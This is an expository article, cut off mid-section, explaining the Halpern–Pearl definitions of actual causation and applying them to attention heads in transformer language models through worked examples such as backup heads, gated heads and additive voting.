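# Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation applied to the components of neural networks

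## Background: a neural network read as a causal model

The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation are three formal criteria for deciding whether one particular event caused another. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern alone published a modified one in 2015. All three start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. But sometimes an event causes an outcome that something else would have brought about anyway. All three definitions handle such cases by looking for the difference while holding certain other facts fixed.

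The test cases in this literature are mostly small stories about rocks, forest fires and elections, but the definitions apply more widely and suit neural networks unusually well. In a network, the events are the activations of its components, and the outcome is its output. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes redundant network components in the vocabulary of actual causation. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from Halpern's work to rank the attention heads of language models, the components that carry information from one word to another.

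### General causes and actual causes

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causation, which concerns kinds of events, from actual causation, which concerns particular events. Roughly following his examples, "smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about type causation, and "David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year" is a claim about actual causation. If David's tumour came from asbestos, the second claim is false, but the first can still be true.

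Most research on network components addresses the type question. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To find out which components mattered, they intervened on one component at a time and measured the change in the average score over many sentences.

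A component that does well on such a measure matters for the behaviour in general, so the average is the right measure for someone who wants to know how the model usually does the task. Explaining a single output is a question of actual causation: on this prompt, with Mary and John and the store, which components caused "Mary" to score higher than "John"? The average can't answer this, because a component could produce the whole preference on half of the prompts and contribute nothing on the other half. On 0.7% of the sentences, the model had no correct preference to explain.

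### Causal models

Claims of actual causation are relative to a causal model. In Halpern's formulation, a causal model consists of exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model, endogenous variables, whose values the model explains, and one equation for each endogenous variable. A context, written u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Halpern considers only acyclic models, in which no variable influences itself, even indirectly. In such a model, the context determines a unique value for every variable, which can be found by solving the equations in order, starting with those for variables that depend only on the context.

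The equations are assignments, so X = U + Y means that the values of U and Y determine X. Unlike an equation in ordinary algebra, it cannot be rearranged as Y = X − U, which would mean that X and U determine Y.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's equation with a constant. All other equations stay the same. The notation [X←x]φ means that the statement φ holds after an intervention that sets X to x, and (M, u) ⊨ [X←x]φ means that this is true in model M and context u.

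An invented model with two equations shows the machinery at work:

X = U
Y = X + U

In the context U = 1, X is 1 and Y is 2. Setting X to 0 replaces the first equation with X = 0 and leaves U at 1, so the second equation yields Y = 1. Thus (M, U=1) ⊨ [X←0](Y=1). If we instead observed that X is 0, we could infer that U is 0, and Y would then be 0 as well. Interventions do not affect upstream variables. For example, (M, U=1) ⊨ [Y←0](X=1), because Y does not appear in the equation for X.

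### Heads, the residual stream and logits

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running contents of these vectors the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

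A layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that works on each position separately. The attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head selects positions to read from, takes some information from them, and writes it to the position where it operates. The heads of one layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the stream. These separate contributions are hard to see in standard descriptions, which stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

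After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. Because the stream is a sum and this last step is linear, a logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula, here with a for the output of the attention layer and m for that of the MLP in layer l:

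logit(w) = Σ a_l · U_w + Σ m_l · U_w + x_0 · U_w

U_w is the column of the final matrix for token w, and x_0 is the original embedding. The attention terms split into one term per head, so each head adds a definite number of points to the score of "Mary" or subtracts them from it.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that a single logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. It equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities, which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives as the reason for using it. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small,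 and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 normalises the size of the final vector before it computes the logits, so the sum above is exact only if the scale is fixed at its value in a given run. Removing one head changes that scale, which slightly changes how much all the others contribute.

### The network is its own causal model

In the causal model, the prompt is the context, and the endogenous variables are the logits and the output of each head at each position. The weights, which are fixed by training, determine the equations. The model is acyclic because each layer takes input only from earlier ones. The effect to explain is an event such as "the logit of 'Mary' is higher than that of 'John'", meaning that the logit difference is positive.

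Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat networks as deterministic causal models in this way. They note that researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a network "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of weather, brains or economies. To carry out [X←x] for a head, one runs the model on the prompt, overwrites the head's output with the vector x, and lets the later layers compute as usual. One then checks whether [X←x]φ is true by looking at the logits. This direct check isn't possible for a forest fire, which can't be rerun without the lightning.

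The activations of a network running on a computer satisfy Halpern's assumption that each variable has finitely many possible values. Textbooks treat activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, so each has a finite, though very large, number of possible values.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, also look for Halpern–Pearl causes of a network's output, but their variables are features of the input. In their running example, a bank's network scores a loan applicant on five yes-or-no features, and the equations describe how the features influence one another. For instance, high expenses without a high income lead to negative cashflow. Because these are claims about the world, Strobel and colleagues have to assume that the equations are right, which isn't necessary when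 the variables are attention heads.

The low-level causal facts are already known, as Geiger and colleagues say of deep learning models generally. We still have to judge which of the many events inside the network count as causes. *What caused what?* (2017), which develops a rival account aimed at systems such as neural networks and logic circuits, observes that most accounts of actual causation aim to match people's intuitive verdicts. Judgements about a network are harder to check this way than judgements about the usual examples, because hardly anyone has firm intuitions about the sixth head in layer nine, as people do about thrown rocks.

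### Removing one head

The simplest criterion is the but-for test used in law, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In Halpern's notation, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if X = x and φ both actually hold and (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′]¬φ for some other value x′. In a network, the test amounts to removing one attention head and checking whether the output changes.

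Removing a head means replacing its output with another value. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zero gave noisy results, because later components may rely on the head's usual output, so they used the head's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names. If a single replacement flips the model's output, the head is a but-for cause, but a replacement that fails to flip it rules out only that one value. Read literally, "some other value" is also too permissive, because replacing a late head's output with a huge vector in favour of "John" would flip the model's output on almost any prompt, whatever the head was doing before. Sensible experiments therefore use only values that the head might plausibly take.

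Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. However, the but-for test misses some causes. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the output, and either is enough to put "Mary" ahead of "John". If only one head is removed, the model still outputs "Mary" because of the other. By the but-for test, then, neither head caused the output, even though the model would have output "John" with both removed.

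This kind of redundancy takes several forms, and the terms for them are used loosely. Dyrkolbotn (2017) remarks in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meaning of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tends to remain elusive. The following definitions are enough for network components.

- **Overdetermination:** two or more active components each suffice for the effect. In Halpern's forest fire, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down.
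- **Preemption:** one component produces the effect and keeps a backup from acting, and the backup would act if the first were gone. Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives.
- **Additive voting:** components each add an amount to a score, and the effect occurs if the total passes a threshold. In a 17–2 election no single vote for the winner was necessary, and no single vote was sufficient.

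A backup head is an attention head whose contribution grows when another head is removed. Wang and colleagues found several in GPT-2 small. In a transformer, the order of the layers plays the same role as timing in the rock-throwing example. *What caused what?* notes that if the two rocks arrive together, the example becomes plain overdetermination. Similarly, heads in the same layer compute in parallel, so a head can suppress only heads in later layers.

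The made-up numbers below show how little the but-for test detects. Removing a head sets its contribution to zero, and the network predicts "Mary" whenever the total logit difference is positive. In the first row, heads A and B each add 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the network contributes −1. In the second, A adds 2 and keeps B at 0, but B would add 2 if A were removed; the rest contributes −1. In the third, A, B and a third head, C, each add 1, and the rest contributes −1.5.

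| Logit difference | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive voting | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The sign pattern is the same in every row. No single removal changes the winner, but removing A and B together does, so someone who records only which name wins cannot tell the cases apart, even after testing pairs.

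The size of the score is more informative. In the first and third rows it falls when A is removed, so a researcher who measures the logit difference would notice A. Mueller expects that when several components of a network push towards the same effect, each will usually make a measurable contribution of its own. But if A and B both feed a later component that is already near the top of its range, removing one barely changes that component's output, and the researcher would not notice A from the size of the score either.

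Preemption is a worse problem for ablation. Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the primary component and miss the backup. That holds only if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. In the second row, B compensates fully, so removing A does not change the logit difference.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use related terms for the connections between components. In their OR gate, a receiving component stays active as long as any one of its senders is active. In their ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up. An OR gate is a fixed feature of the network, but whether overdetermination occurs depends on the prompt. If only one of an OR gate's two senders is active on a prompt, and the other stays inactive when the first is removed, the active sender is an ordinary but-for cause.

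A further experiment, removing A while holding every other head at its value from the intact run, distinguishes preemption from the other two cases in the table. The output stays "Mary" in the overdetermined case, where B still adds its 2, and in the voting case, where B and C bring the total to 0.5. In the preempted case B stays at 0, so the total drops to −1 and the output flips to "John".

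## The three definitions, clause by clause

We can look for a hidden dependence by removing head A while holding the other heads at their values from the intact run. The Halpern–Pearl definitions generalise this kind of test. Each specifies which variables we may hold fixed, and at which values, while we change the candidate cause. The modified definition allows only the values the variables actually have, whereas the original and updated definitions also allow other values.

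Pearl published a definition of his own in chapter 10 of *Causality* (2000), according to Hitchcock's *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021). Halpern and Pearl then published the original Halpern–Pearl definition in a 2001 conference paper, *Causes and Explanations* (online copy 2013), and the updated one in the 2005 journal version of the same title (online copy 2008). They changed the definition because Mark Hopkins and Pearl had found a counterexample in which a gun is loaded but nobody fires it. Halpern's 2015 modified definition deals with that case and several others. His later book gives all three definitions and presents the modified one as his best, according to *Actual Causality*, a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) derives twelve further definitions and recommends one of them instead.

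### The clauses they share

Each definition has three clauses, AC1, AC2 and AC3, and the definitions differ only in AC2. X can stand for several variables and x for a list of their values, so X = x may be a single event, such as "Suzy throws", or a conjunction, such as "Suzy throws and Billy throws". As before, φ is the effect, M the model and u the context.

**AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ

The candidate cause and the effect must both have happened. If Suzy didn't throw, her throw can't be a cause, although her failure to throw might be.

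**AC3.** X is minimal: no strict subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 requires that a cause contain nothing unnecessary. In Halpern's example, a dropped lit cigarette starts a fire. Without AC3, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause of the fire. Because AC3 refers to AC2, it also has three versions, one for each definition.

### The four forms of AC2

**AC2(a).** The endogenous variables can be divided into two sets, Z and W, with X in Z, so that for some values x′ of X and w of W,

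(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ

W contains the variables we hold fixed, and the setting W = w is the contingency. The variables in Z, apart from X, follow their own equations. The condition is that the effect does not happen if we impose the contingency and change the candidate cause from x to x′. When W is empty, this is the but-for test.

AC2(a) alone is too easy to satisfy, because we may choose w freely. Some contingencies prevent the effect by themselves, and under one of those, even an event with no influence on the effect would satisfy AC2(a). The original definition therefore adds a second condition that uses the same W, w and Z.

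**AC2(b).** If z is the list of values that the variables in Z actually have, then for all subsets Z′ of Z,

(M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w, Z′←z]φ

AC2(b) requires that the effect still happen when we impose the contingency but leave the candidate cause at its actual value, no matter which variables in Z we also restore to their actual values. Halpern calls AC2(a) a necessity condition and AC2(b) a sufficiency condition. Halpern and Pearl describe the variables in Z as the active causal process that leads from X to φ, and AC2(b) is meant to exclude contingencies that interfere with this process. They prove that we can restrict Z to variables on a path from X to the effect without loss of generality. For an attention head, those variables are components in later layers and the logits.

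**AC2(bᵘ).** For all subsets W′ of W and all subsets Z′ of Z,

(M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z]φ

The superscript stands for "updated". The condition requires the effect to happen even if we impose only part of the contingency and let the remaining variables of W follow their own equations. Since W′ can be the whole of W, anything that satisfies AC2(bᵘ) also satisfies AC2(b).

**AC2(aᵐ).** There is a set W of variables outside X, and there are values x′ of X, such that if w is the list of values that W actually has, then

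(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ

The superscript stands for "modified". The formula is the same as in AC2(a), except that w must consist of actual values. The condition holds if we can freeze some variables at their actual values and change the candidate cause so that the effect does not happen. The experiment with head A has this form.

| Definition | Clauses | Values we may give W | The effect must survive, with X = x, under |
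|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | AC1, AC2(a), AC2(b), AC3 | any | the whole contingency |
| Updated (2005) | AC1, AC2(a), AC2(bᵘ), AC3 | any | every part of the contingency |
| Modified (2015) | AC1, AC2(aᵐ), AC3 | actual values only | no separate condition |

The labels are Halpern's. The 2005 paper calls the updated clause just AC2(b), which is confusing when read alongside the 2001 paper. It also calls this version of the definition preliminary, because the final version lets the modeller rule out far-fetched settings.

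A **witness** is a triple (W, w, x′) that satisfies AC2, where W is the set of variables we hold fixed, w gives their values, and x′ is the alternative value of the cause. If the conjunction X = x satisfies all three clauses, each event in it is **part of a cause**.

### Suzy and Billy with only their throws

In the rock-throwing story, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's would have. The simplest model has three variables. ST is 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she doesn't, BT does the same for Billy, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. With ∨ for "or", the equation for the bottle is

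BS = ST ∨ BT

In the actual context, ST = BT = BS = 1. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because the bottle still shatters if we set ST to 0.

Under the original definition, we can use the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw, so the witness is W = {BT}, w = 0, x′ = 0. With BT at 0, the bottle stays intact if Suzy doesn't throw, which satisfies AC2(a), and shatters if she does, which satisfies AC2(b). The updated definition adds only the case in which we leave BT alone. Billy then throws as he actually did, and the bottle shatters. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause under both definitions, and so is Billy's, because the equation is symmetric in the two throws.

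The modified definition gives a different answer, because Billy did throw. Whether we freeze BT at 1 or freeze nothing, the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does. (Freezing BS would fix the effect itself.) Neither throw alone is a cause. But if we change both throws to 0, the bottle stays intact, and no smaller change does this. So ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 is a cause, and each throw is part of it.

None of the definitions distinguishes Suzy from Billy in this model. Halpern and Pearl attribute this to the model, since the same equation would describe two rocks hitting the bottle at the same instant. The equation omits the fact that Suzy's rock hit first, which is what makes her the cause.

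### Adding which rock hits

Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables: SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The equations become

SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The table gives the solution of the equations under six interventions.

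| Intervention | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST←0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST←0, BT←0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ST←0, BH←0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT←0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT←1, ST←0, BH←0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw still fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock hits if hers doesn't. The earlier witness (W = {BT}, w = 0, x′ = 0) still works under the original and updated definitions. With Billy not throwing, the bottle shatters exactly when Suzy throws. If she throws, it still shatters when SH, BH or BS is restored to its actual value.

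The modified definition needs another witness, since BT was actually 1. This time one exists, with W = {BH}, w = 0 and x′ = 0. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. Halpern notes that this witness also works for the other two definitions.

Now try the same with Billy. Under the original and updated definitions, the obvious contingency is that Suzy doesn't throw, so W = {ST} and w = 0. The bottle then depends on Billy, and AC2(a) holds. But BH is in Z, and its actual value is 0. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, write out the formula that would have to be true:

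(M, u) ⊨ [BT←1, ST←0, BH←0](BS=1)

The last row of the table shows that it is false. Billy's throw therefore fails AC2(b) under the original definition and AC2(bᵘ) under the updated one, both with Z′ = {BH}. If we could not restore variables in Z, his throw would pass both clauses, because with ST at 0 and BT at 1 his rock hits and the bottle shatters.

That rules out one contingency. Halpern leaves the others to the reader, but a short argument, worked out here, rules them out too. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH. If we put BH in W, his throw makes no difference under the contingency, so AC2(a) and the sufficiency condition can't both hold. Putting BS in W fails for the same reason, since it fixes the effect whatever Billy does. BH and BS must therefore both be in Z. For the bottle to stay intact when Billy doesn't throw, the contingency must also set SH to 0. But then,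 if we let Billy throw and restore BH to its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle still stays intact, so the sufficiency condition fails and no witness exists.

Under the modified definition, Billy's throw fails AC2(aᵐ). We can freeze variables only at their actual values, and SH is 1 because Suzy's rock hit the bottle. SH stays 1 whichever other variables we freeze, so the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws.

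One might suspect that SH and BH smuggle the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl take the worry seriously. They first consider giving BS three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock and shattered by Billy's. This yields the right verdict, but they say that it "borders on cheating", because the model then already identifies the cause. The hit variables are less blatant, but they still name the owner of each rock, so the 2005 paper adds a model that doesn't. It has one pair of equations for every time i:

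H_i = T_i ∧ ¬BS_(i−1)
BS_i = BS_(i−1) ∨ H_i

The bottle is hit at time i (H_i = 1) if someone throws then and it isn't already broken. It is broken at time i if it was broken before or is hit then. Suzy throws at time 1, Billy throws at time 2 and nobody throws at time 3. Suzy's throw is still a cause of the bottle's being broken at time 3, and Billy's is not. The outcome depends on Billy's throw only under a contingency that leaves the bottle intact after Suzy's turn. If we then restore H_2 to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays intact, so the sufficiency condition fails again. The verdict now follows from the order of events, without a variable for whose rock broke the bottle.

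### Why sufficiency concerns only the outcome

AC2(b) would be simpler if it required every variable in Z to keep its actual value under the contingency. Halpern and Pearl use a voting example to reject this requirement. Two people both vote for a measure. A machine records the total, M = V_1 + V_2, and the measure passes if M is at least 1. To show that the first vote is a cause, we consider the contingency in which the second voter is opposed. M then drops from 2 to 1, but the measure still passes. If M had to stay at 2, neither vote would be a cause. AC2(b) allows this contingency because it requires only that the outcome stay the same.

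The same applies to a language model, where changing one head's output alters the residual stream for every later layer, at least slightly. A clause that required all downstream activations to stay exactly the same would exclude almost every contingency that involves an earlier head. Pearl's definition from 2000 had this problem, so nothing in the voting machine example counts as a cause of the measure's passing under it.

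### Why freezing needs no sufficiency clause

The modified definition has no clause like AC2(b) because its other conditions already guarantee sufficiency. It allows w to contain only actual values, so the interventions in AC2(b) and AC2(bᵘ) would set X, some of W and some of Z to the values they already have. This changes nothing, so the effect still happens, by AC1.

In 2001, Halpern and Pearl noted that freezing variables at their actual values satisfies AC2(b) automatically. They wanted a broader class of tests because of an example in which two arsonists set fire to a forest and either match alone would burn it down. The fire depends on one match only if we suppose the other was unlit, "contrary to facts". If the definition allowed only freezing, neither match alone would count as a cause.

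In 2015 Halpern accepts that consequence and counts the two matches together as a cause. He thinks that when we argue that Suzy rather than Billy broke the bottle, we point to the fact that her rock hit it and his didn't, not to a contingency in which Billy never threw. He also sees an advantage in distinguishing a fire that needed both matches, where each is a cause by itself, from one that either match could have started, where only the pair is a cause. Under the original and updated definitions, each match is a cause in both cases. The drawback is that people ordinarily call each match a cause of the fire, and under the modified definition we have to say "part of a cause" to get the same answer.

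Pearl's own definition had made a related distinction between actual and contributory causes. An event was an actual cause if the dependence appeared with W at its actual values, and a contributory cause if it appeared only with W at other values. Halpern remarks that the original and updated definitions lost this distinction, and that it partly returns in the difference between causes and parts of causes.

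### Which definition is strictest

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions by taking W to be empty. AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) then both reduce to the but-for test, which X = x passes by assumption. Sufficiency holds because setting X and other variables to the values they already have changes nothing, so the effect still occurs. AC2(bᵘ) adds no further cases to check when W is empty. Minimality holds because X = x is a single event.

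Halpern's second result is that each part of a cause under the modified definition is by itself a cause under the other two. The idea is to move the other parts into the contingency. If a cause has two parts, X_1 = x_1 and X_2 = x_2, then changing both variables to x_1′ and x_2′ removes the effect while some set W is frozen at its actual values. To show that X_1 = x_1 is a cause under the original definition, we add X_2 to W and set it to x_2′. Changing X_1 to x_1′ then completes the same intervention as before, so AC2(a) holds.

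The remaining condition is sufficiency. If it failed, the effect would be absent in some case where X_2 is set to x_2′ and every other variable we set, including X_1, has its actual value. Then X_2 = x_2 would satisfy AC2(aᵐ) without X_1, which contradicts the minimality of the pair. The updated definition adds cases in which we impose only part of the contingency. If that part includes X_2, the same argument applies. If it doesn't, every variable we set has its actual value, so the effect remains by AC1. The same reasoning works for larger sets.

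The result explains why each throw in the throws-only model, which is part of a cause under the modified definition, is a full cause under the other two. It also implies that Billy's throw in the model with hits can't even be part of a cause under the modified definition, because it isn't a cause under the original one.

The converse fails, and Halpern shows this with an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake. Three switches, A, B and C, each have positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp is on if at least two of them are in the same position. In the actual case, A = 1 and B = C = −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match. In the contingency where B is at 1 and C stays at −1, the lamp is on with A at 1, because A and B match, and off with A at 0, because all three differ. AC2(a) and AC2(b) therefore hold. AC2(bᵘ) holds too, because if we leave B alone, it matches C again. So although A matched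 neither of the other switches, A = 1 is a cause under the original and updated definitions.

Under the modified definition, A = 1 is not a cause, because we can't move B and C while testing A. It isn't part of a larger cause either, because B = −1 and C = −1 are each but-for causes, so any set containing A and one of them would not be minimal. Halpern thinks this is the right answer, because the position of A made no difference to the lamp.

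AC2(bᵘ) requires everything that AC2(b) requires, so a single event that is a cause under the updated definition is also a cause under the original. The reverse can fail, as in the unfired gun example. For single events, then, being part of a cause under the modified definition is the hardest condition to meet, and being a cause under the original definition is the easiest.

### Single events and sets

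Nothing in the wording of the original definition prevents a cause from being a conjunction, but no conjunction ever qualifies. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved this, and so, independently, did Hopkins. For two events, the reason can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose that X_1 = x_1 and X_2 = x_2 together satisfy AC2(a) and AC2(b) under some contingency. Keep the contingency, leave X_1 at its actual value and change only X_2. There are two possibilities:

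- The effect survives whichever variables in Z we restore. Then X_1 = x_1 satisfies AC2 alone, with the changed value of X_2 added to the contingency.
- The effect disappears for some choice of restored variables. Then X_2 = x_2 satisfies AC2 alone, with X_1 and the restored variables added to the contingency at their actual values.

Either way, one event is enough, and the pair violates AC3.

The 2005 paper repeats the claim that causes are always single events, but the proofs were for the 2001 definition. Halpern later showed that the claim is false for the updated 2005 definition, as Aleksandrowicz and colleagues report. Conjunctive causes seem to be rare under that definition. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, observes that the cause was a single event in all the examples in the literature.

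A small model, made up here, shows how a conjunction can arise. Let A be an early component that is active in the actual context, and let B and C be later components that copy it. The effect E occurs if A is active or if both copies are:

B = A
C = A
E = A ∨ (B ∧ C)

All four variables have the actual value 1. Under the original definition, B = 1 is a cause because, under the contingency A = 0 and C = 1, E occurs exactly when B = 1. By symmetry, C = 1 is also a cause.

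The updated definition excludes both B = 1 and C = 1 as individual causes. E depends on B only if the contingency sets A to 0. Under AC2(bᵘ), we can make that change without the rest of the contingency. C copies A, so it also becomes 0, and E no longer occurs even though B is still 1. The conjunction B = 1 ∧ C = 1 does pass. With A set to 0, E occurs if B and C are both kept at 1 but not if both are changed to 0, and the contingency contains no other variables. Since neither event passes alone, the pair is minimal and is therefore a cause.

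The reconstruction above fails for the updated definition at this point. It adds one member of the pair to the contingency, but AC2(bᵘ) lets us stop holding that member fixed, and its value may then change in response to other changes.

Under the modified definition, B and C are not even parts of a cause in this model, because A stays at 1 unless it belongs to the candidate cause. A = 1 is a but-for cause by itself, so it is a cause under all three definitions. Causes made up of several events are still much more common under the modified definition than under the updated one. Whenever either of two events would have been enough for the effect and no other variable records which one produced it, we have to change both to remove the effect, so the cause is the pair.

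## What each definition says about redundant heads

Five small networks show where the three definitions disagree about attention heads. In each network, a head is 1 if active and 0 if silent, and the effect is Y = 1, meaning the network prefers the right name to the wrong one. The prompt fixes the value of any head that has no equation of its own. Several of these networks have the same equations as a story that Halpern analyses, so his verdicts apply to them. The translation into heads is new to this report, as is any verdict without a named source.

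When the candidate is a single event that actually happened, AC1 holds and AC3 holds automatically. The verdict then depends entirely on AC2.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose heads A and B both copy "Mary" to the output, and either is enough:

Y = A ∨ B

Both heads are active on this prompt. The equation is the same as the bottle's in the model with only the two throws, so the results are the same. Under the original and updated definitions, A = 1 is a cause, with witness W = {B}, w = 0, x′ = 0. By symmetry, B = 1 is also a cause.

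Under the modified definition, A = 1 fails AC2(aᵐ) because we can freeze B only at its actual value, 1. The conjunction A = 1 ∧ B = 1 is the cause, and each head is part of it.

If the "or" becomes an "and", so that Y = A ∧ B, turning off either head removes the effect. Each head is then a but-for cause, and so a cause by itself under all three definitions. The pair is no longer a cause under any of them, because it contains a smaller cause.

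### A primary head and its silent backup

In the next network, head P writes the name and keeps a backup head B from acting:

B = ¬P
Y = P ∨ B

P is on, so B is off. If we turn P off, B turns on and the network still ranks the right name higher, so P is not a but-for cause. But if we hold B at 0 while turning P off, Y falls to 0. The witness is W = {B}, w = 0, x′ = 0. Since 0 is B's actual value, the modified definition permits this test and counts P = 1 as a cause. The other two definitions also count it as a cause, with the same witness, because Y is 1 whenever P is on, whether we leave Y alone or restore it to 1.

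The backup head, B, is not a cause under any of the definitions. B = 1 fails AC1 because B wasn't active. B = 0 satisfies AC1, but switching B on can only help to bring about the effect, so B = 0 fails AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) except under contingencies that set Y to 0 directly. Those contingencies fail the sufficiency condition, and the modified definition doesn't allow them.

A real backup head needs input. Let H be an earlier head that supplies it, so that B = H ∧ ¬P, and suppose H and P are both active. H then corresponds to the throw by Billy, whose rock never reached the bottle, and it fails all three definitions for the same reasons. P is still a cause under all three.

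Philosophers divide preemption into early and late. On one common reading, the backup process is cut off before the effect occurs in early preemption, and by the effect itself in late preemption. On this reading, preemption between heads within a single run of a transformer is always early, because the network computes the logits only after every head has finished. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, note that other authors draw the line differently.

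### A gated head

A head can also do its usual work without anything later using the result. Suppose A copies a name to a position where a later head could pick it up, B determines whether the later head looks there, and C writes the name to the output by a separate route:

Y = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

On this prompt A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Nothing picks up A's copy, and C does the work.

This case has the same structure as the example that led Halpern and Pearl to update their definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his. Halpern shows that A's loading is a cause of the death under the original definition, though hardly anyone would call it one. The witness is W = {B, C}, w = (1, 0), x′ = 0. With B on and C off, Y depends on A, and the only other variable we could restore to its actual value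 is Y itself.

The updated definition rules this out because we must also consider imposing only part of the contingency. If we turn C off and leave B alone, B keeps its actual value of 0:

(M, u) ⊨ [A←1, C←0](Y=0)

The effect disappears although A is on, so AC2(bᵘ) fails. No other contingency satisfies the condition, since A makes a difference only when B is on and C is off. Under the modified definition, A fails AC2(aᵐ) because C stays on and Y stays at 1 whichever variables we hold at their actual values. A isn't part of a larger cause either, because removing the effect requires turning C off, and C = 1 is a but-for cause by itself.

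The original definition gives the wrong answer here only because the model leaves out the later head. If we add that head's output as a variable, G = A ∧ B, the effect becomes Y = G ∨ C. Y then depends on A only through G, so if C is off and G is restored to its actual value of 0, then Y = 0. This violates AC2(b), so A is no longer a cause under the original definition. A researcher who includes every head as a variable will see this disagreement less often than one who works with a few selected heads.

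### A suppressor with nothing to suppress

Some heads push the network away from a wrong answer. Let D be a distractor head that would put the wrong name ahead, and let S be a suppressor that cancels it:

Y = S ∨ ¬D

On this prompt the suppressor is active, but the distractor is inactive anyway. Halpern discusses the corresponding story under the name "bogus prevention", which he takes from Hitchcock. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Halpern expects most people to say that the antidote did not cause the survival.

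S = 1 is still a cause under the original and updated definitions. The witness is W = {D}, w = 1, x′ = 0, because the right answer would have depended on the suppressor if the distractor had been on. AC2(bᵘ) doesn't rule out this witness, because leaving D at 0 also gives the right answer.

Under the modified definition, we can freeze D only at 0, and the network then gets the name right with or without S, so S = 1 alone fails AC2(aᵐ). Turning S off and D on together changes Y to 0, but neither change does so alone. The cause is therefore the pair S = 1 ∧ D = 0, and the suppressor is only part of it. Halpern finds this less unreasonable than calling the antidote a cause outright, though he allows that intuitions may differ.

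The problem with this example is more general. If we write N for ¬D, so that N = 1 means the distractor is inactive, the equation becomes Y = S ∨ N, which is also the equation for two duplicate heads. A definition that uses only equations and values therefore has to treat the idle suppressor exactly like one of two heads that both wrote the name. Halpern's remedy is to add information to the model about which situations are normal.

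### Heads that add up

Most heads in a transformer contribute to a sum. Suppose that heads A, B and C add 3, 2 and 2 points to the score of the right name when they are on, and that the effect occurs if the total is at least 4:

Y = 1 if 3A + 2B + 2C ≥ 4

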